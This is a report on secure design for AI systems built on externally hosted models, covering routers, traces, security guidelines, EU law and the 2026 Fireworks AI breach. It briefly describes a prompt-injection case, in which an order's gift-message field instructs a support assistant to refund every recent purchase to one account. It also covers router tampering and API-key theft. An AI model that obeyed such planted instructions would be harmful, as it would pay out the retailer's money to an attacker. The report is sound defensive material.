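# Secure design for AI systems built on externally hosted models and APIs

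## How a system built on someone else's model works, and who controls each part

Many AI products run on a model that belongs to another company. The builder, the organisation that makes the product, writes an ordinary application that sends requests over the internet to a model host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. The host may have trained the model itself or may serve one that someone else trained and published. Requests and replies travel through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to send requests to another. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that the host uses to identify and bill the caller. Anyone who has the key can usually make calls as its owner, so thieves steal keys to use or resell the access, a practice called LLMjacking.

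A builder who uses an externally hosted model avoids the cost of training and running one. But the builder then depends on a component it cannot inspect or repair, and usually passes customer data and credentials to several other companies. How much this matters depends on the system's layout.

Suppose a kitchenware retailer puts a support assistant on its website. The assistant calls a hosted model, reads order records and can issue refunds. A customer logs in, writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked, and asks for a refund.

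### The path of one customer question

The retailer's application adds a system prompt and tool descriptions to the customer's message before sending it on. The system prompt contains the retailer's standing instructions on tone and refund policy. The tool descriptions cover each tool the model may request, here an order look-up and a refund. Each description is only text that gives the tool's name, its purpose and the format of the details to fill in.

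The model replies to this first message with a tool call, a structured request for the surrounding software to do something. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's reply into the text a person reads and the payload that software executes. Only the payload affects what happens to the money.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the sequence. The application sends a request with the available tools, receives a tool call, runs the matching code itself, sends the result back in a new request, and receives another reply. The kettle refund takes two tool calls. The first names an order, and the application fetches the record from the retailer's database. The application sends that record to the host in a second request, and the model returns a tool call for a refund of 40 dollars. The application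 checks the amount and instructs the payment company. It then sends a third request, and the model returns the sentence that the customer reads. A system that calls a model in a loop like this and carries out its tool calls is an agent.

Each request repeats the earlier exchange, so by the end the host has received the customer's message three times and the order record twice. It has not received the database password or the payment credential, because the retailer's own code looked up the order and paid the refund. Oracle's *Function Tools in OCI Generative AI* contrasts tools of this kind, which return control to the builder's application, with tools that run on the host's platform. A retailer that used the second kind for refunds would have to give the host's platform access to the payment account.

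Many builders put a gateway or a router between their application and the host. A gateway is software that the builder runs to send requests to one or more hosts, and a router is a third-party service that does a similar job on its own machines. Both can help builders who use several models or run into hosts' rate limits. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on records from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, found that over 70% of organisations use three or more models. The share among all builders may be lower, because Datadog's customers lean towards cloud services. The report also counted nearly 8.4 million calls in March 2026 that failed because the caller had hit a host's rate limit.

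The table follows the kettle question through each pair of hands.

| Stage | Who can read the data | Who can change it | Credential in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to application | Customer, retailer | Customer, retailer | Customer's login session |
| Through a gateway | Retailer | Retailer, and whoever wrote the gateway's code | Internal key from the retailer, then the host's API key |
| Through a router | Router company | Router company | Key that the router issued, then the router's own key for the host |
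| At the model host | Host | Host | The API key that arrived with the request |
| Reply and tool call | Host, any router, retailer | Host, any router, retailer | None beyond the open connection |
| Order look-up | Retailer | Retailer | Database credential |
| Refund | Retailer, payment company | Retailer, payment company | Access token for the payment account |
| Stored trace | Retailer, and any supplier that keeps a copy | Anyone with write access to the store | Log-in to the store |

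The access token in the refund row is a credential that lets one service act in another on a user's behalf, within stated permissions. Data or control crosses a trust boundary whenever it passes to a party the builder does not control. A request sent through a gateway first crosses one at the host, while a request sent through a router crosses one earlier, at the router, which is run by another company the retailer has to vet.

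### What encryption covers

Every link in this path normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind ordinary secure web pages. TLS protects data only while it travels over a single connection between two machines. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the official standard for the web's message format, adds no protection of its own and leaves confidentiality to the underlying connection.

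A router ends the application's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the host. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the router therefore holds the prompt, the reply and every tool input and output as plain text while it handles the request. This is how such a service normally works, and it does not require breaking the encryption. The host also needs the plain text to run the model. The padlock in the customer's browser shows only that the connection from the browser to the application is encrypted.

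A router that can read a reply can also alter it. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found some routers doing so, and no model provider enforces a cryptographic check that would expose the change. One possible remedy is attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program is running on a remote machine. The processor runs the program in a sealed region that even the machine's operator cannot read, computes a fingerprint of the exact code, and signs it. The client sends its data only if the fingerprint matches the one it expects. Xie and colleagues built a router on this principle, but they point out that attestation only proves which code is running, so somebody still has to audit that code to know it is harmless.

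A trace is a stored record of an AI system's inputs, replies and actions. It remains after the chat closes, and several companies may hold one. The retailer wants it for disputes and may keep it with a monitoring supplier, and the router and the host may also keep logs. Oracle recommends letting its API manage the state of the conversation, which leaves a copy with the host. Fielding et al. class web logs as confidential and advise operators to purge personal details once they are no longer needed for security, auditing or fraud control. This advice applies more strongly to the kettle trace because it holds the complaint and the whole order record, while the logs they discuss record who requested which page. However, a retailer that purges too early will have no record to examine if a wrong refund comes to light.

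No public count shows how much of the world's AI use passes through hosts and routers. The best recent figure covers a single router, OpenRouter. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, up from 5.4 trillion in the week of 1 December 2025. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) OpenRouter acknowledges that its traffic is not the whole market. Its share was small at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's API alone handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025). That is roughly eleven times OpenRouter's daily average, based on the December 2025 figure in its 2026 report.

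Token counts also overstate the growth in use, because agents resend so much text at every step. In October 2026 the average request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens when it came from an agent and about 3,500 when it came from a person. Between early January and late November, paid tokens rose 52-fold while spending rose 8.4-fold. Even going by spending, a large and fast-growing volume of business data now passes in plain text through a company that neither wrote the application nor trained the model.

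### Three ways to obtain a model

If the retailer buys access from the model's developer, it can inspect its own requests and the replies, but little else. It cannot see the weights (the numbers that training produced, which determine the model's behaviour) or the software that serves them. Only the developer can repair the model, but a developer that discovers a new attack on its model can watch for it across all customers and respond centrally. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) points out that models users download lack this central monitoring and quick patching. The retailer can still patch everything around the model, including the code that checks a refund before paying it. It can switch off the refund tool and leave the rest of the assistant working, or revoke the key and stop everything. It cannot keep the model running if the developer withdraws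 it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, which lets a cloud company or specialist host serve the model to others. Open-weight models accounted for 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026, although closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. The retailer can download the same weights and test them on its own machines, and it can often move to another host that serves the same model if its current one fails or raises prices.

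The system's builder cannot see whether the host runs the weights the developer published. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes model names in hosted APIs as claims with no cryptographic evidence behind them. A host may also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which can change the model's accuracy without changing its name. If the developer publishes a corrected version, the host decides when to install it. The host also reads the order records, as the developer would have.

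Self-hosting, where the builder runs an open-weight model on machines it controls, removes that reader. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for analysing computer logs, notes that prompts and replies then stay inside the organisation's trust boundary, where it can restrict access, set its own logging rules and keep data in a required country. The retailer also knows which weights it is running, and no supplier can retire them or turn them off.

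The hardware can be expensive. *Ventor-QTest* cites the official guide to Kimi K2, an older open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. The guide gives 16 GPUs (the processors that run large models) as the minimum for one long-context set-up. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* reports that organisations with tight budgets mostly run much smaller models, and leaves open whether effective safety is possible at that size. A retailer that runs its own model to protect its data might therefore end up with one that is easier to fool.

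Having the weights does not make the model easy to repair either. Programmers can usually patch an ordinary program once they find the flaw, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that it may be impossible to patch a language model so that it generates only safe outputs. People who run a model offline may also never learn of an update. The retailer becomes responsible for following new releases and for protecting the server, the stored prompts and the documents that the model draws on.

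A neglected server quickly attracts scans and attacks. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no authentication by default, so anyone who can reach the machine can use it. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) put four decoy servers on the internet that imitated Ollama without running a model, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. In 84 days, from late June to September 2026, the decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated scans that looked for servers and listed their models. Others were attempts to install cryptocurrency miners, reach files outside the permitted folders, or tamper with the models.

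The total overstates the number of serious attackers, since the typical address sent two or three requests and one sent more than 60,000. Decoys also record only attempts, so they cannot show how often a real server would have been compromised. They do show that strangers send requests to exposed servers, and Elzer and colleagues cite a count of nearly 20,000 Ollama servers open to the internet. Ollama can also forward prompts to models in the cloud, so a retailer that installs it on its own machine should check that the data stays on that machine.

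In prompt injection, a model treats text from an outside source as instructions. *LLM4Log* notes that systems using tools or retrieved documents face this problem wherever the model runs.

### Design terms and three kinds of risk

A builder's supply chain is all the outside software, models, data and services that its system depends on. For the assistant, that means the gateway's code or the router, the model and its host, the payment company and any monitoring supplier. These suppliers can change after the builder has chosen them. In August 2026, for example, OpenRouter (2026) told more than 10 million developers and companies that it was joining Stripe, a payments firm. Supply-chain risk comes from something the builder obtained from outside. A routine update to the retailer's gateway could contain code that copies the host's API key to a stranger, even though the retailer's own code is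 as safe as before.

Deployment risk comes from how the builder connects the parts and what it allows each one to do. The retailer might give the assistant a payment token that can refund any order. An attacker could then place an order and write in the gift-message field that the assistant should refund every recent purchase to one account. The look-up tool would return the message with the rest of the order record, and the model could follow the instruction. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. If the token could refund only the logged-in customer's orders, up to the price paid and to the original card, the same attack would yield at most one undeserved refund.

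Setting that limit takes little work if the retailer does it before writing the refund tool, and much more once other software relies on the broad token. This is the reason for the principle of secure by design, which means making security a requirement from the first design decision and giving customers safe defaults. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 by the British and American cyber security agencies (NCSC and CISA) with partners abroad, urges builders that use hosted models to follow this principle.

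Maintenance risk arises over time, even if nobody attacks the system. The retailer tested its refund policy against one version of the model, and a different version may apply the same instructions more generously. Some hosts offer a snapshot, a dated version they promise not to change, which keeps the behaviour steady until the host retires it. The retailer must test a successor before then, and many builders seem slow to switch. In March 2026, GPT-4o was still the most common model in the records that Datadog examined, although OpenAI had already removed it from the ChatGPT interface and its future in the API was uncertain.

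## What security agencies and EU law ask of builders

In November 2023, NCSC, CISA and agencies from 16 other countries published guidelines urging builders to make AI systems secure by design. The guidelines are mainly for organisations like the retailer, which use a model hosted by someone else or call an external API. They call such an organisation a "provider" because it puts an AI system into service under its own name, and also a "user" of the model it buys. The retailer is therefore responsible for protecting its customers and can expect some protection from its host.

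The text places considerable demands on companies that sell access to models, some of which (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) contributed to it. The agencies divide their advice into four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They mostly describe what a careful builder does and leave the builder to work out how.

### The four stages of the 2023 guidelines

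At the design stage, the builder checks whether the task needs AI. It also models the threats by working out who might attack the system and what would happen to customers if the AI component misbehaved or an attacker took control of it. The product's requirements should determine whether the builder trains a model, adapts an existing one or calls one through an API.

The agencies ask a builder that picks an outside model provider to carry out due diligence on that provider's security, and to put "appropriate controls" on data that leaves the organisation. Their example is to make users log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive. That would suit an office worker about to paste a contract into a chatbot. It suits the kettle refund less well, because every message goes to the host anyway, and a customer who has to confirm each one will soon click without reading. The retailer would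 achieve more by holding back data that the model does not need.

If an AI component can trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to another system, the builder should restrict what it can do and, if necessary, add fail-safes outside the model, which can be ordinary code. The builder should also apply the principle of least privilege and make the safest settings the default. Users should have to opt in to riskier features after reading an explanation of them.

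At the development stage, the builder requires its AI suppliers to meet the standards it already applies to other software. If a supplier cannot meet them, the builder follows its existing policy for accepting or refusing risk. For mission-critical systems, it has an alternative ready in case a supplier stops meeting its security criteria. A supplier could fail those criteria even while its service is running, for example if an intruder has just stolen customer data from it.

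The same stage covers record-keeping. The builder documents its models and system prompts, tracks versions and can restore a known good state after a compromise. It treats logs as sensitive data and protects their confidentiality, integrity and availability. Integrity is easy to overlook, but if the assistant wrongly refunds a kettle and an attacker can edit the trace, the retailer loses its best evidence of what happened.

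At deployment, the agencies ask builders to plan for security incidents, which they regard as inevitable. This includes training staff to respond and keeping offline backups of critical resources. Builders should release a system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming, in which testers attack it to find weaknesses. They should also tell users about the system's known limitations, which parts of security users are responsible for, and where their data may go. The agencies also ask providers to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. A builder benefits when its own host does this, because the logs may be the only way to see that a stranger has been using its API key.

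After launch, the builder should monitor inputs and outputs for both sudden and gradual changes in behaviour. It should treat major updates like new versions, because changing the data, model or prompt can change what the system does. Providers should help by offering preview access and versioned APIs.

The guidelines also call for automatic updates by default. The two pieces of advice are compatible for ordinary software, because a security patch seldom changes what the program is for, but less so for a hosted model. If the host automatically moves every customer to a new version, the retailer cannot test it first. Using a snapshot avoids this but delays any security improvements in the new version.

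### The guidelines applied to the support assistant

For the kitchenware retailer, the advice comes down to about a dozen decisions.

1. The assistant handles complaints and refund requests. Delivery tracking stays on an ordinary web page, because it does not need a model.
2. Before signing up, the retailer reviews the security of the host and of any router, and writes down why it accepted them.
3. Only logged-in customers can ask about orders. The record that goes to the host leaves out the street address, telephone number and card details.
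4. The assistant can refund only the customer's own order, up to the price paid and to the original card. A member of staff approves refunds above a limit that the retailer sets.
5. The retailer's own code enforces those limits, whatever the model replies.
6. Any new tool starts with permission to read and nothing else. Somebody has to decide to let it change things.
7. If the host fails or no longer meets the retailer's security criteria, questions go to a second model or to a contact form that staff answer.
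8. Few people can read the traces, and the assistant cannot edit them. Each trace has a deletion date.
9. A named person can revoke the API key and switch off refunds at any hour, and has practised doing so.
10. Before launch, testers try to talk the assistant into refunds it should refuse.
11. The chat page tells customers that another company processes their messages, and whether that company may train on them.
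12. A new model version, system prompt or tool description goes through the same tests as the first one did.

The retailer can carry out most of this list on its own. The second, eleventh and twelfth decisions require the host to answer questions about its security, disclose what it does with messages, and give notice before it changes the model. The fourth and fifth depend on no one else, and they limit the loss if the host, the router or the model turns out to be untrustworthy. A small builder with a week to spend on security should probably start with those two.

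### What later texts added

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) turned the guidelines into something closer to a checklist. It contains 13 principles, each with numbered provisions that use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The code is voluntary, so an organisation must meet the requirements only if it wants to claim that it follows the code. The government argued that AI needed its own code because it faces risks that ordinary software does not, such as poisoned training data and prompt injection, and that companies in the supply chain needed to know what baseline to meet.

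The code became the basis for a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard. Builders don't have to follow the standard unless a contract or a law requires it.

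Both texts assign each principle to named roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system, and a system operator deploys and maintains one. The retailer is probably both, since it built and runs the assistant. Both texts also add a fifth stage, end of life, when an organisation retires a system and securely deletes its data and configuration. For the retailer, that would include traces held by suppliers, which are easy to forget.

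Some provisions of the ETSI standard go further than the 2023 guidelines. An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured component must justify the choice in writing, carry out a risk assessment and add mitigating controls. One acceptable justification is that no other supplier existed. The operator must share this documentation with end-users. Builders must also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so a developer's published test results are not enough. Operators must tell end-users before updating a model, which a builder can do only if the host gives it advance notice.

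The next addition concerned suppliers. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is the New Zealand cyber agency's copy of a guide to AI supply chains that Australia first wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of changes (2026) dates the current edition to March 2026, when agencies from seven other countries joined it. The guide divides the supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Hosts and routers are third-party services, and the guide lists risks for these that include weaknesses in the supplier's own supply chain, intrusions at the supplier, and resources shared among its customers. It also warns of gaps when each side assumes the other is responsible for a task.

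NCSC-NZ is more concrete on this last component than the 2023 guidelines. It advises builders to raise security early and write their requirements into the contract. The guide suggests limits on using the builder's data for training, a say in where the data resides, audit rights, continuity requirements and a written division of responsibilities. It also says suppliers should have to report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. This is the most useful passage in the document for a builder on a hosted model, but it takes up less than a page. The much longer chapters before it, on training data and model files, cover problems that the host has to solve and that the builder can do little about beyond asking the host.

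The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, is the joint work of six agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Its firmest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive process could be simplified or dropped instead of handed to an agent.

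One of the guide's invented scenarios resembles the kettle refund. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up account details. It adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing what the component can reach, and grants it broad access when the system starts. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions made at start-up, so it carries out sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. Because the company's agents are poorly isolated from one another, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

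To prevent this, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking permission at every request and replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends. Builders should keep a registry of trusted third-party components and let the agent use only approved versions of approved tools. A person should approve actions that are hard to reverse or would cause serious harm if wrong, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Builders should increase the agent's autonomy in steps. The retailer might first let the assistant draft refunds for staff to approve, and later let it pay small ones by itself.

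It is unclear whether the guide would permit even that. A $40 refund is a small risk, but the assistant reads customers' order records, which many people would call sensitive. The agencies give no threshold. They note in their introduction that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, which suggests that many organisations have set different limits. A builder that does not host its own model cannot follow some other recommendations, such as adding adversarial examples to the model's original training or monitoring its internal workings.

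### Component inventories

A builder needs to know what its product contains to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's software components and their dependencies on one another. Governments have promoted SBOMs for years, and since 2023 the American agency CISA has argued that they should also include AI models.

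In June 2025 the cyber agencies of the G7 countries set out the idea of an inventory for AI systems in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) listed what such an inventory should contain, in seven groups of entries. One group describes the inventory itself, and the others cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

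Several entries fit a product built on a hosted model. One describes data flows and can include the APIs of external services that the system uses. Another covers how the system uses data, such as whether anyone uses the data to improve a model and what the API logs. The retailer could complete both with some help from its suppliers' documentation, and could also enter the model's name, its producer and the version that the host advertises.

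The retailer could not verify the entry for the model's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and two copies of a model with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its hash, but the retailer never receives the file, so it could only copy a value from the host and trust it. For the same reason, the ETSI standard's requirement that developers publish hashes for the model components they make available protects people who download models but does little for those who call them through an API.

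The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells anyone compiling an inventory to write "unknown" when a producer gives no version. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) also calls for marking unknown information explicitly. It updates the general list for all software and extends to AI software and cloud services. The rule is sensible because an inventory that records the model version as unknown at least shows the retailer where it has to trust someone else.

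Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, support such inventories but criticise the G7 list. None of its 48 fields is mandatory, so it sets no minimum that a customer could cite. Some fields, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in differently. The G7 also did not repeat the open process with industry and security researchers that produced the original list for ordinary software. Friedman and Leiserson want a shorter list that most producers could complete today. Without one, they expect some companies to collect too little and others to spend money on data that nobody uses.

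The retailer could fit a useful inventory on one page: the gateway or router and its version, the libraries it uses, the model and its host, the payment company, every supplier that keeps traces, and the credential each one holds. If a supplier reports a breach, that page shows which keys to revoke. It cannot show whether the host has changed what it serves under the same model name.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

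Unlike the voluntary guidance above, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is binding. It places its main duties on the manufacturer, the company that markets a product under its own name. The Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU whose expected use involves a connection to a device or network. Websites are excluded unless they support the functions of such a product. The assistant on the retailer's web page would therefore probably not be covered, but the same assistant inside a shopping app that customers install would probably be part of a product.

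The Act also counts "remote data processing" as part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and if the manufacturer designed and developed the software that does the processing or had this done under its own responsibility. The retailer's server, which looks up orders and pays refunds for the app, meets both conditions. A hosted model meets the first but normally not the second, because the host designed it for customers in general. Under the Act's recitals, cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility do not count.

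The builder must still consider the model. Manufacturers must assess their product's cyber security risks and exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that those components do not compromise the product. The gateway's code and the library that calls the API are clearly components. The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system, and it is arguable whether a service that the app only calls fits that definition. This matters little in practice, because the retailer's risk assessment would seem incomplete if it left out the model, which decides when to ask for a refund.

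CISA notes that the Act also requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. A host may well retire a model sooner, so a builder that ships an app needs a plan for replacing the model during the support period.

A manufacturer must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and a final report on an incident within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. Because the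 first deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware, a host that is slow to disclose a problem does not put the retailer in breach. The delay does leave customers exposed for longer, which is a good reason to ask for prompt notice of incidents in the contract.

The Act entered into force in December 2024. Under the timetable in the adopted text, the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products that were already on the market. The other main duties, including risk assessment and component due diligence, apply from 11 December 2027. An app being designed now will probably still be on sale then, so its builder should plan for these duties.

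### What the AI Act makes model providers disclose

Due diligence depends on information, and since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to supply it. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own systems. Providers must prepare documentation for those companies and keep it up to date. The documentation must give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own duties under the Act.

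The required contents include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means needed to integrate the model, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider may protect trade secrets. This information helps the retailer choose a model but is much less useful afterwards. The list does not cover how the host stores prompts, who can read them, or whether an intruder has been in the system, and it does not give builders a right to be warned before a model changes.

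This duty also does not apply to every supplier. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and basic technical information public, are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The duty falls on whoever places the model on the market, which need not be the company that hosts it. A retailer that buys access to an open-weight model from a specialist host could therefore find that neither the developer nor the host owes it this documentation.

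The Act does not require an inventory of components as such, but Friedman and Leiserson point to its rules on technical documentation, which cover software components and the origin of data. Those rules apply to high-risk systems, which would not normally include a refund assistant. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that the voluntary G7 inventory could help companies meet some of the Act's obligations, which may give some a reason to start one.

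### Responsibility without leverage

NCSC and CISA want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. They reason that users, including builders who incorporate someone else's model, usually lack the visibility or expertise to understand and address the risks. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell its customers what risk they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

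This is a convincing account of who could act. The host can separate its customers' data, keep prompts for less time, or fix a flaw once for everyone, none of which the retailer can do. But the argument gives the host no reason to act. If customers stop trusting the retailer after an order record is stolen, the host loses at most one small account. A large bank may be able to negotiate audit rights, but a kitchenware shop that signs up online with a credit card has to accept the host's standard terms or find another host, whose terms may be similar.

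The wording of the ETSI standard reflects this imbalance. It requires a builder that works with an external provider to carry out due diligence ("shall"), but only recommends that the builder ensure the provider follows the standard ("should"). It also only recommends that developers support operators through model changes, for example with preview access and versioned APIs, although this is the help a builder most needs from its host.

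The UK government considers that the British version probably does not cover organisations that sell models or components without developing or deploying them, and refers them to its general codes for software and governance. A router company could argue that it belongs in this group, although its software reads every prompt.

The Cyber Resilience Act instead holds the manufacturer of the finished product answerable to the authorities, even for risks from other companies' components. This is harsh on small builders, but it gives every manufacturer a reason to demand better terms from hosts. A host that loses sales over its terms may change them for everyone, so small builders could benefit from terms that larger customers obtained. Friedman and Leiserson rely on a similar mechanism when they propose using contracts, government purchasing and regulation to create demand for AI inventories.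 They describe the incentives and market signals as immature, so this demand has not yet developed on any scale.

Evidence that organisations follow the guidance is thin, and most of it shows only that they approve of it. DSIT, the British department for science and technology, received 123 responses when it consulted on the code, and 80% supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a standard. Support for individual principles ran from 83% to 90%. Most of the responses came from organisations, which chose to take part, and supporting a voluntary principle did not commit them to following it. The guidance has clearly influenced other guidance, since the European standard builds on both the 2023 guidelines and the British code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

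Friedman and Leiserson found several companies selling tools to create AI inventories and at least two open-source projects. They also know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI inventories internally, possibly in anticipation of government requirements. They still call practical use "nascent". Both advocate inventories, so they had good reason to report wider use if they had seen it.

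The 2023 guidelines, the ETSI standard and the two joint guides do not compare builders who follow their practices with builders who do not, so they do not show whether the practices reduce harm. NCSC-NZ cites a survey in which most organisations had suffered AI-related data leaks, which is evidence that the problem is real but not that the practices prevent it. The agencies argue that acting early prevents costly redesigns and protects customers in the meantime. This is plausible and fits long experience with other software, but the agencies do not quantify the benefit.

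The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible" because existing evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. They advise builders to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For the retailer, this favours refunds that staff can cancel before the money leaves the account.

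## The Fireworks AI breach of October 2026: customer data and keys held by a model host

Containment matters just as much when the failure is at a supplier. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs open-weight models for other businesses. It has more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Notion, which makes workspace software, and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, later told their users that attackers had obtained data through Fireworks. News reports also traced a theft of Uber drivers' licence details to Fireworks.

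In the kettle refund example, the host receives only the text of each request. Many hosts also offer to train a model on a customer's data, test it on the customer's own examples, or process a large file overnight. The retailer might ask its host to sort a year of complaints by cause to learn why people return kettles. The host would then need a stored copy of thousands of conversations, or a credential for the retailer's own storage. Uber, Notion and Cursor all appear to have lost stored data of this kind rather than live requests.

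### Two intrusions in three weeks

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to the company's disclosure, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. An evaluation job tests a model on a customer's examples. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and developers often put API keys there to keep them out of the code. The variables the intruder read included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or live requests.

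By 9 November, Fireworks had reported further findings from Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks investigations team it had hired. The attacker had also reached account and billing information and, in a limited set of accounts, had obtained secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a detailed account in Chinese, lists addresses, invoices, account balances and usage records among the billing data. Fireworks does not store payment card numbers, so the attacker did not get those.

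The same bulletin described another intrusion, which came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, the intruder went through the provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this the same day and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after 25 October. A customer could have reviewed Fireworks carefully without learning about the cloud provider.

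According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026), Fireworks found no impact on its products Inference (which answers live requests), the Training SDK and Nexus. This is reassuring but provisional, because the investigation was still going on. In October, Fireworks had also reported no evidence of access to datasets. That statement may have been accurate when written, if the attacker took the datasets on 24 October. Alternatively, the theft may have happened earlier and investigators found it only later. In either case, a customer that relied on the October statement would have ruled out dataset theft too soon.

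Fireworks blames a financially motivated LLMjacking group that resells access to models, but has not explained how the group obtained the internal credentials.

### Uber: licences in a store built for a vendor

Uber told American state regulators that the theft affected 149,346 people, according to *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* (Delgado, 2026). The attackers reached images of driving licences and the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them as text. The data was in a cloud storage environment that Uber had built for one vendor's work. Uber has not said publicly why an AI company needed the data. The extracted text suggests that a model was reading the licences, but this is a guess.

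Reports conflict on whether Uber has confirmed that the vendor was Fireworks. Stan (2026) writes in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* that it has, but Delgado, writing two days later, says it has not. The dates are consistent with the vendor being Fireworks. Uber says the vendor told it on 9 October that internal credentials had been stolen, and Fireworks published its first bulletin that day.

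Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, the intruder read Uber's data on 7 October, and Fireworks warned Uber on 9 October. Uber immediately cut its data connections. By 13 October the investigation had established that the intruder used the credentials to reach Uber's data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026). Uber filed its notices on 10 November. The first state counts that reporters found added up to 7,870 people, about a twentieth of the eventual total.

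If the vendor was Fireworks, the theft took place after Fireworks knew it had an intruder. A warning within hours might have let Uber close the store in time. This is a good argument for requiring prompt incident reporting in contracts, as NCSC-NZ recommends. The published dates don't give the hour of the discovery or the theft, so even a 24-hour deadline might have been too late.

Uber's cloud security team oversaw the store but received no alert. The company says this was because the intruder used valid credentials, which made the access look to the storage service like the vendor's.

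### Notion: six days of changing information

Notion used Fireworks to serve open-weight models inside its product and to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how their staff use AI. The timeline that Notion (2026) published shows that a builder may at first know little about its own exposure.

On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had accessed a small set of its data. Notion examined the set, which contained synthetic test data and no customer data. It still disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted all its data in the Fireworks system.

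On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might have accessed customer data after all. Two days later, it confirmed the final dataset and gave Notion a copy. Notion found chat transcripts from the Insights feature in it. On 9 November, Notion contacted the affected customers, who made up fewer than 1% of its workspaces.

In six days, the known loss went from invented test conversations to real ones. Nothing suggests that the attackers took anything new in that time. Fireworks was still working out what the attackers had already taken, and Notion had to wait for the answer. The deletion on 4 November could not remove copies the attackers had already made.

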